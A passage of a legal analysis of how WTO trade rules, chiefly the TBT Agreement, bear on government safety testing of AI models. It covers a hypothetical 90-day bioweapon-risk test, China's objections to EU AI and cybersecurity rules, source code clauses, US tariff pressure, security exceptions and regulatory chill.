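The third premise is also plausible, because rules for digital products attract more objections than most. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, estimated that WTO members had notified about 500 measures on digital products by July 2024 and had raised 51 trade concerns about them. That is about one concern for every ten notifications, compared with one for every 65 across all products. Azevedo got the digital figures by sorting the results of a keyword search by hand, but a few sorting mistakes would not explain so large a gap.

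### A 90-day test in a state laboratory

A hypothetical rule shows which features of a test the treaty disfavours. Suppose country B bans AI models that can give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, and requires every powerful model to spend 90 days in a state laboratory before release. The laboratory receives the model's weights and repeats the whole test after each update. A developer in country A sells its model on sealed servers that hospitals and banks install on their own premises, so a product crosses the border but the weights stay secret.

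Article 5 covers this test because the laboratory checks whether a model meets a product requirement. In the palm oil dispute between Malaysia and the EU, Azevedo recounts, the panel read "procedure" broadly enough to include verification and auditing, but the procedure still had to relate to requirements that products must meet. If country B demanded the test without banning anything, Article 5 might not apply, and country A would probably have to challenge the testing requirement under Article 2.

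| Article | Duty | Country B's position |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Equal access to testing | Safe if domestic developers face the same test |
| 5.1.2 | No stricter than necessary | Safe on thoroughness, exposed on the fixed length |
| 5.2.1 | Prompt testing | Exposed if the work takes less than 90 days |
| 5.2.3 | Only necessary information | Unclear |
| 5.2.4 | Confidentiality | Depends on how the laboratory handles the weights |
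| 5.2.7 | Limited retesting after changes | Exposed |
| 5.4 | Use of international guides | Probably safe |
| 6.1 | Acceptance of foreign results | Exposed if the law allows no exceptions |

The definition of a "powerful" model could conflict with Article 5.1.1 even if everyone takes the same test. If country B's best domestic model falls just below the threshold and every model above it is foreign, country B would need evidence that the danger rises at about that point. The article also gives foreign suppliers access to on-site testing where the procedure provides for it, so country B could not test domestic models at their developers' offices while requiring foreign developers to send their weights abroad.

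Under Article 5.1.2, the seriousness of the risk helps country B. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do far more harm than a faulty railway wheel, so a panel would probably accept a very thorough test. Country A would do better to challenge particular features of the test. It could propose that testers question the model remotely with its safeguards switched off. British and American institutes have already tested closed models this way, so country B could hardly call it impracticable. But country B could answer that a thief might extract the weights from a stolen server and retrain the model, and that the laboratory can measure this danger properly only by doing the same retraining.

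The 90 days are harder to defend. Article 5.2.1 contains no deadline, and the panel on genetically modified crops judged delays by the reasons for them. If the laboratory finishes in 30 days and the law makes the developer wait another 60, country B has to explain what the wait adds. A queue would raise the same problem. If each test takes 90 days, a laboratory that can run three at a time completes about 12 a year. If developers submit 20 models a year, eight are still waiting after the first year and 16 after the second. A shortage of specialists might excuse the first backlog, but it would be a weaker excuse for the second, especially if country B could use the fees it charges to hire more people.

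Country B might argue that the weights are a sample, like the kettle a manufacturer sends to a laboratory, and so fall outside the limit on information demands in Article 5.2.3. However, anyone who copies the weights has the entire model, whereas a sample kettle is not enough to mass-produce kettles. The best compromise may be to let the laboratory ask for the weights only when questioning the model leaves doubt about whether it complies.

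Companies that offer their models only online have the most to lose by giving their weights to a laboratory, since companies that publish their weights have already disclosed them. But the TBT Agreement probably does not cover online-only models, so the companies that offer them would have to rely on GATS or on the source code clauses in other trade agreements to protect their secrets.

A secure room without an internet connection would help country B's case under the confidentiality duty in Article 5.2.4. Country B would plainly breach the article if it shared the weights with a state-owned competitor. It would be much harder to prove that country B had shared them with its own hackers, who might look for weaknesses in foreign banks.

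Country B will also want to keep its test questions about biological weapons secret, because publishing them could help people seeking such weapons and let developers train their models to pass. Article 10.8.3 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. However, Article 5.2.2 requires that a developer whose model fails be told enough to correct the fault. Country B might have to describe the kind of dangerous help the model gave without revealing the questions.

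The retesting requirement is probably the weakest part of the rule, because Article 5.2.7 allows only as much retesting as a change makes necessary. If the developer in country A updates its model every month, it needs 12 full tests a year, which would use up the laboratory's capacity. The developer's customers would also wait at least three months for each security fix, so the rule could make them less safe.

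Country B can reply that a small amount of extra training sometimes changes a model's behaviour a great deal, or that a retrained model is a new product. A short check after each update, followed by a full test only if the results change, would be easier to defend. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment.

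Article 5.4 causes country B little difficulty. ISO's published guide lets testers choose techniques according to risk, so a test for biological weapons could follow it. ISO has not finished its more specific guide on red teaming. If country B wanted to depart from a guide, it could cite national security or public health.

Country B's position under Article 6.1 is worse if its law accepts only the state laboratory's results. It could amend the law to allow results from other laboratories and still refuse a particular report, citing the differing scores in the government institutes' trials. Moving the testing to a private laboratory would not avoid the treaty, because Article 8.2 lets a central government rely on private procedures only if they also comply with Articles 5 and 6.

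Country B could correct most of these problems and still test for the same danger. It would need to finish each test as soon as the work allows, screen updates before testing them, and let officials consider foreign results. A country that objected to the purpose of the tests would have to complain under Article 2.2, where complainants have a poor record.

### China's objections to the AI Act

The closest real case began in March 2022, when China raised a trade concern in the TBT Committee about the draft AI Act. Azevedo reports that China first objected to the definition of an AI system and to giving authorities access to source code. In November 2022 and at later meetings, it added concerns about conformity assessment and penalties. The Act became law in 2024.

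| Subject | China's objection | The EU's answer | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Too broad | Technology-neutral, and based on the OECD's definition | Closer to the OECD's wording, without the draft's list of techniques |
| Source code | Remove the authorities' right of access | Authorities must give reasons and need the code to assess high-risk AI | Access remains, as a last resort |
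| Conformity assessment | Concerns about the procedures | Companies follow the assessment that the relevant laws require | The main procedures remain |
| Penalties | Disproportionate | Same model as the EU's data protection law | Highest maximum rises from 6% to 7% of turnover; the maximum for most other breaches falls from 4% to 3% |

The change to the source code rule is the most relevant to country B. The draft let an authority see the code of a high-risk system if this was necessary to assess conformity and the authority gave reasons. Article 74 of the final Act also requires that tests and audits based on the company's data and documents have first been exhausted or proved insufficient.

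The draft Act would have let the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems see source code where necessary. Annex VII of the final Act instead lets them examine the trained model, including its relevant parameters, after other reasonable means have failed. Those parameters include the weights, so the EU kept a power much like country B's but made it a last resort.

Two of the four provisions moved towards what China wanted, but that is weak evidence that China caused the changes. Companies and member states also wanted a narrower definition, and the OECD revised its own definition while the EU was negotiating the Act. China did not get the source code provision removed, and the maximum penalty increased. Azevedo found the committee's discussions superficial and noted that governments settle many concerns bilaterally, without making the outcome public. A private exchange could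 therefore have had more effect than the minutes show.

### "Non-technical" risks in the Cybersecurity Act

China's objections in 2026 concern a proposed rule that applies to suppliers as well as products. On 20 January the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as posing cybersecurity concerns, taking account of their laws and practices. Suppliers established in those countries, or with certain links to them, would count as "high-risk". They could not provide key information and communications technology to EU organisations in 18 critical sectors or obtain European cybersecurity certification.

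MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, submitted comments to the Commission on 17 April, calling the idea of "non-technical risk" highly subjective and arbitrary. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that China repeated the complaint at a WTO meeting in May. China said the proposal could breach most-favoured-nation and national treatment rules, and that the EU lacked sufficient grounds to invoke the national security exception. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the accounting firm KPMG estimated that replacing Chinese suppliers would cost €367.8 billion over five years. The chamber represents companies that would lose business, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

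In June China took the matter to the WTO's services council. According to Kanth (2026, *WTO*), China argued that the EU had committed to opening its markets for data processing, database services and computer maintenance, and that excluding Chinese suppliers would break those commitments. It also cited the duty in GATS Article VI to administer general measures reasonably, objectively and impartially.

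The EU can argue on the merits that testing a router today cannot show whether a foreign government will order the manufacturer to send out a harmful update next year. An AI model can likewise pass every test and then change. A government worried about such orders therefore has to examine the supplier's legal position as well as the product.

That argument does not settle whether the proposal is lawful. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*, Van den Bossche (2026), a former member of the Appellate Body, expects a complainant to succeed fairly easily with discrimination claims under the GATT and GATS. Claims under the TBT Agreement would be harder because it is less clear that the agreement applies, and the EU could argue that its treatment of the suppliers reflects a legitimate regulatory distinction. Van den Bossche also thinks the EU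 would struggle to show that a blanket exclusion is necessary for cybersecurity.

Governments are on safer ground under trade law if they test every developer's AI models in the same way. A ban based on the developer's home country would need a much better justification. Both China and the EU belong to the interim appeal arrangement, so a dispute over the Cybersecurity Act could end in a binding ruling on this point. China has also threatened countermeasures, which it could take without waiting for a ruling.

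### Trade agreements that protect source code

Many newer trade agreements limit demands for secret information more directly than Article 5.2.3 does. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Companies wanted such clauses because some governments had demanded source code in return for market access, and the code could then reach a competitor.

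The scope and exceptions of these clauses vary considerably.

| Agreement | What it protects | Main room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | Excludes critical infrastructure; governments may require changes to the code to comply with the law |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A regulator may demand them for a specific investigation, inspection or examination |
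| EU–New Zealand agreement | Source code | Regulators and conformity assessment bodies may check compliance with the law, before or after sale |

Critics argue that the clauses hinder AI audits. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for Germany's consumer federation that such a clause could restrict the EU's ability to regulate AI. An auditor may need to look inside a system before anyone has evidence of harm, but an exception for a "specific" investigation could be read as requiring a suspicion first. Most exceptions cover only public authorities, which leaves private auditors, researchers and journalists in an even weaker position.

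Defenders reply that regulators keep the access they need, and that companies will cooperate more readily if they trust governments to protect their code. They can also argue that examining one model before its release counts as a specific examination. The wording of the American agreement supports either reading. The EU–New Zealand text leaves little to dispute, at least for official testers.

Source code is also less useful for testing modern AI than the argument suggests. Testers can learn little from the code that runs a large model about whether the model will help make a weapon, because that depends mostly on the weights. No programmer wrote the weights, so a clause that protects only source code may not cover them. But a developer could argue that they form part of the software or express an algorithm. A country that wants to test models would be wise to settle whether such a clause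 covers weights before signing it.

The AI Act provides the best evidence that these clauses affect AI rules. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a news report, describes internal European Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the report, the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft Act, and the Commission restricted authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. Since the Commission wrote the draft, this probably happened before its publication in April 2021, almost a year before China complained. As the fourth premise predicts, no foreign government had to object, but the pressure came from a separate trade agreement, not WTO law.

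The WTO talks on electronic commerce nearly produced a similar clause. The United States had long promoted protection for source code, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for the proposals on source code and free flows of data, saying it wanted to leave room for the domestic debate about regulating large technology companies. The negotiators then left these subjects out of the text they settled in 2024, so the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce does not restrict access to AI source code.

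Trade agreements can also help testers. Azevedo counted five with provisions specifically on AI, and most of them encourage cooperation on trustworthy and ethical use. The agreement between Britain and Singapore goes furthest, mentioning joint testing opportunities and algorithmic transparency. Sekine points out, however, that the EU does not promote AI governance in its own trade agreements. It has accepted limits on access to code in these agreements but has not used the agreements to win support for its AI rules.

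### American pressure outside the WTO

The United States has put more direct pressure on foreign AI rules than the TBT Committee has, usually without claiming a breach of WTO law. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose a code of practice for developers of the most powerful models. The Commission published the code that July anyway. In August President Trump threatened substantial tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

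American officials made the link again in November 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the EU that it could get relief from steel and aluminium tariffs if it changed its approach to digital rules. In December the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral, a French AI developer. Both statements concerned digital regulation generally, and online platform rules more than AI tests.

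The United States has also obtained promises on source code from individual countries. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. Two years earlier, the United States had refused to support a WTO clause on source code, so its position depends a good deal on who is in office and which countries it is negotiating with.

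In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs. The administration then turned to other laws, including section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and said that new investigations would cover discrimination against American technology companies. Section 301 lets the United States act against foreign practices it considers unreasonable, even if they breach no trade agreement. A country whose AI test complies fully with the TBT Agreement could therefore still face a US tariff.

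WTO law gives some protection to a country whose AI rules lead the United States to impose tariffs on its goods. A tariff on that country alone would probably breach the most-favoured-nation rule and might exceed the tariff limits that the United States has accepted. The country could win a panel ruling, but the United States could block it by appealing. American economic power, rather than WTO law, would put the country's AI test at risk.

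It is unclear how far this pressure has worked. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone duties in the AI Act came during these disputes, and critics saw it as a concession to Washington. But the Commission would have had reasons to postpone the duties without any American threat, because the technical standards were late and more than 40 European companies had asked that July for a two-year pause.

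### Safety, uncertainty and security as defences

A government facing a complaint under WTO law has several defences. Protection from biological weapons and from faulty medical AI falls under health and safety, which Article 2.2 names as legitimate aims, and the protection of fundamental rights could qualify too. Azevedo notes that when the EU notified the draft AI Act, it included health or safety and the prevention of deceptive practices among the Act's aims. Both are on the treaty's list, but the notification's other aims, "quality requirements" and "harmonization", are not.

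Scientific uncertainty is a less dependable defence. Under Article 2.2, a government may rely on "available scientific and technical information". It could cite tests in which current models helped with dangerous tasks, even if nobody knows how often criminals would succeed with such help. But in food disputes, uncertainty has not excused poor procedure. The EU could not use it to justify suspending decisions on genetically modified crops, and Japan could not justify testing every variety of apple by citing a theoretical possibility.

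Uncertainty about AI should therefore affect how thorough a test is, not how long an application waits. It also gives a government a reason to revise its rules. Under Article 2.3, a government must not maintain a technical regulation if its aims no longer exist or if changed circumstances allow a less restrictive one. For example, if defences against engineered viruses improve greatly, a government might need to review a ban that was reasonable in 2026.

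Several articles of the TBT Agreement mention national security, but the agreement has no general security exception. Its preamble states that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interest, and a panel can use those words to interpret the agreement's obligations. The GATT has a general security exception in Article XXI, but it is unsettled whether a government can use it to defend against a claim under the TBT Agreement.

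Article XXI lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances. These include war or another "emergency in international relations", certain dealings in weapons and military supplies, and matters relating to nuclear materials. The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. If that is correct, almost any AI rule could escape review.

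WTO panels have rejected the American position. In 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed. An emergency meant something like armed conflict, acute tension or general instability, and ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. In an emergency, a government has considerable freedom in how it responds, provided that the measure is plausibly connected to the security interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency.

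A 2020 ruling showed that the plausibility requirement has some force. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and declined to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari sports channel. The panel, applying a similar exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, accepted that there was an emergency but could not see how declining to prosecute the broadcaster protected Saudi security.

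The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. Panels found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency that could justify its metal tariffs. Another panel rejected its security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The labelling case is closer to product regulation than the tariff cases are. Hong Kong had included a claim under the TBT Agreement, but the panel decided the case under the GATT and did not rule on that claim. The United States then blocked these reports by appealing.

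Under these rulings, country B could not defend its test merely by calling it a security measure. In peacetime, a general worry about misuse is probably not an emergency in international relations. Van den Bossche similarly concludes that political differences with China would not be enough to justify the EU's proposal on high-risk suppliers as a security measure. If country B were at war with country A, it could almost certainly keep out country A's models.

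Article XXI also protects action that governments take under their United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires countries to adopt effective laws to stop private groups from making or acquiring biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A government could argue that an AI test helps it carry out this duty. No panel has considered this argument, and the resolution does not mention AI. Still, the argument suits a test of whether an AI system can help someone make biological weapons much better than the emergency clause does, though it would not cover a test of accuracy or bias.

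### Evidence of regulatory chill

Researchers use the term "regulatory chill" when a government delays, weakens or abandons a rule because it fears a trade or investment claim. The effect is hard to measure because governments rarely publish the rules they decided not to propose. They may also blame trade law for a decision they made because of cost or industry lobbying.

Tobacco packaging provides some of the best evidence both for and against this argument. New Zealand announced in February 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging but wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's law. Its parliament did not pass its own law until September 2016. Tobacco companies also warned several African governments, including those of Namibia and Togo, that stronger packaging rules could breach international agreements. These countries had far less money for lawyers than Australia.

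Britain and Ireland adopted plain packaging laws in 2015 and France did so in 2016, all before the WTO panel ruled in June 2018. New Zealand also went ahead before the ruling. Australia kept its law in force throughout the WTO litigation, which lasted more than eight years, and won. More than twenty countries have since adopted plain packaging, so the chill delayed the policy in some countries but did not stop it.

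WTO law may not have caused most of that delay. Philip Morris had also sued Australia under an investment treaty, which let the company bring a claim itself and seek compensation. A tribunal dismissed that case in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law nine months later. WTO rulings award no such compensation, so they give a government less reason to abandon a rule in advance.

The clearest sign of trade law deterring AI regulation is the Commission's internal documents, though only one news report describes them and they concern a separate trade agreement. Evidence from the TBT Committee suggests the opposite. WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) records a Chinese concern about the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for digital products and lists no other member in support. The EU adopted those rules in October 2024, and had already adopted the AI Act after two years of Chinese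 questions.

The EU is a poor guide to how smaller countries would behave. It has experienced trade lawyers, a market that developers do not want to lose, and enough economic weight to retaliate. A country with a small AI agency might copy a mild foreign test because it lacks the resources to defend a stricter one, and that choice would not appear among the trade concerns raised at the WTO. It would probably worry more about American tariffs or about developers withholding their models than about Article 5.2.7.
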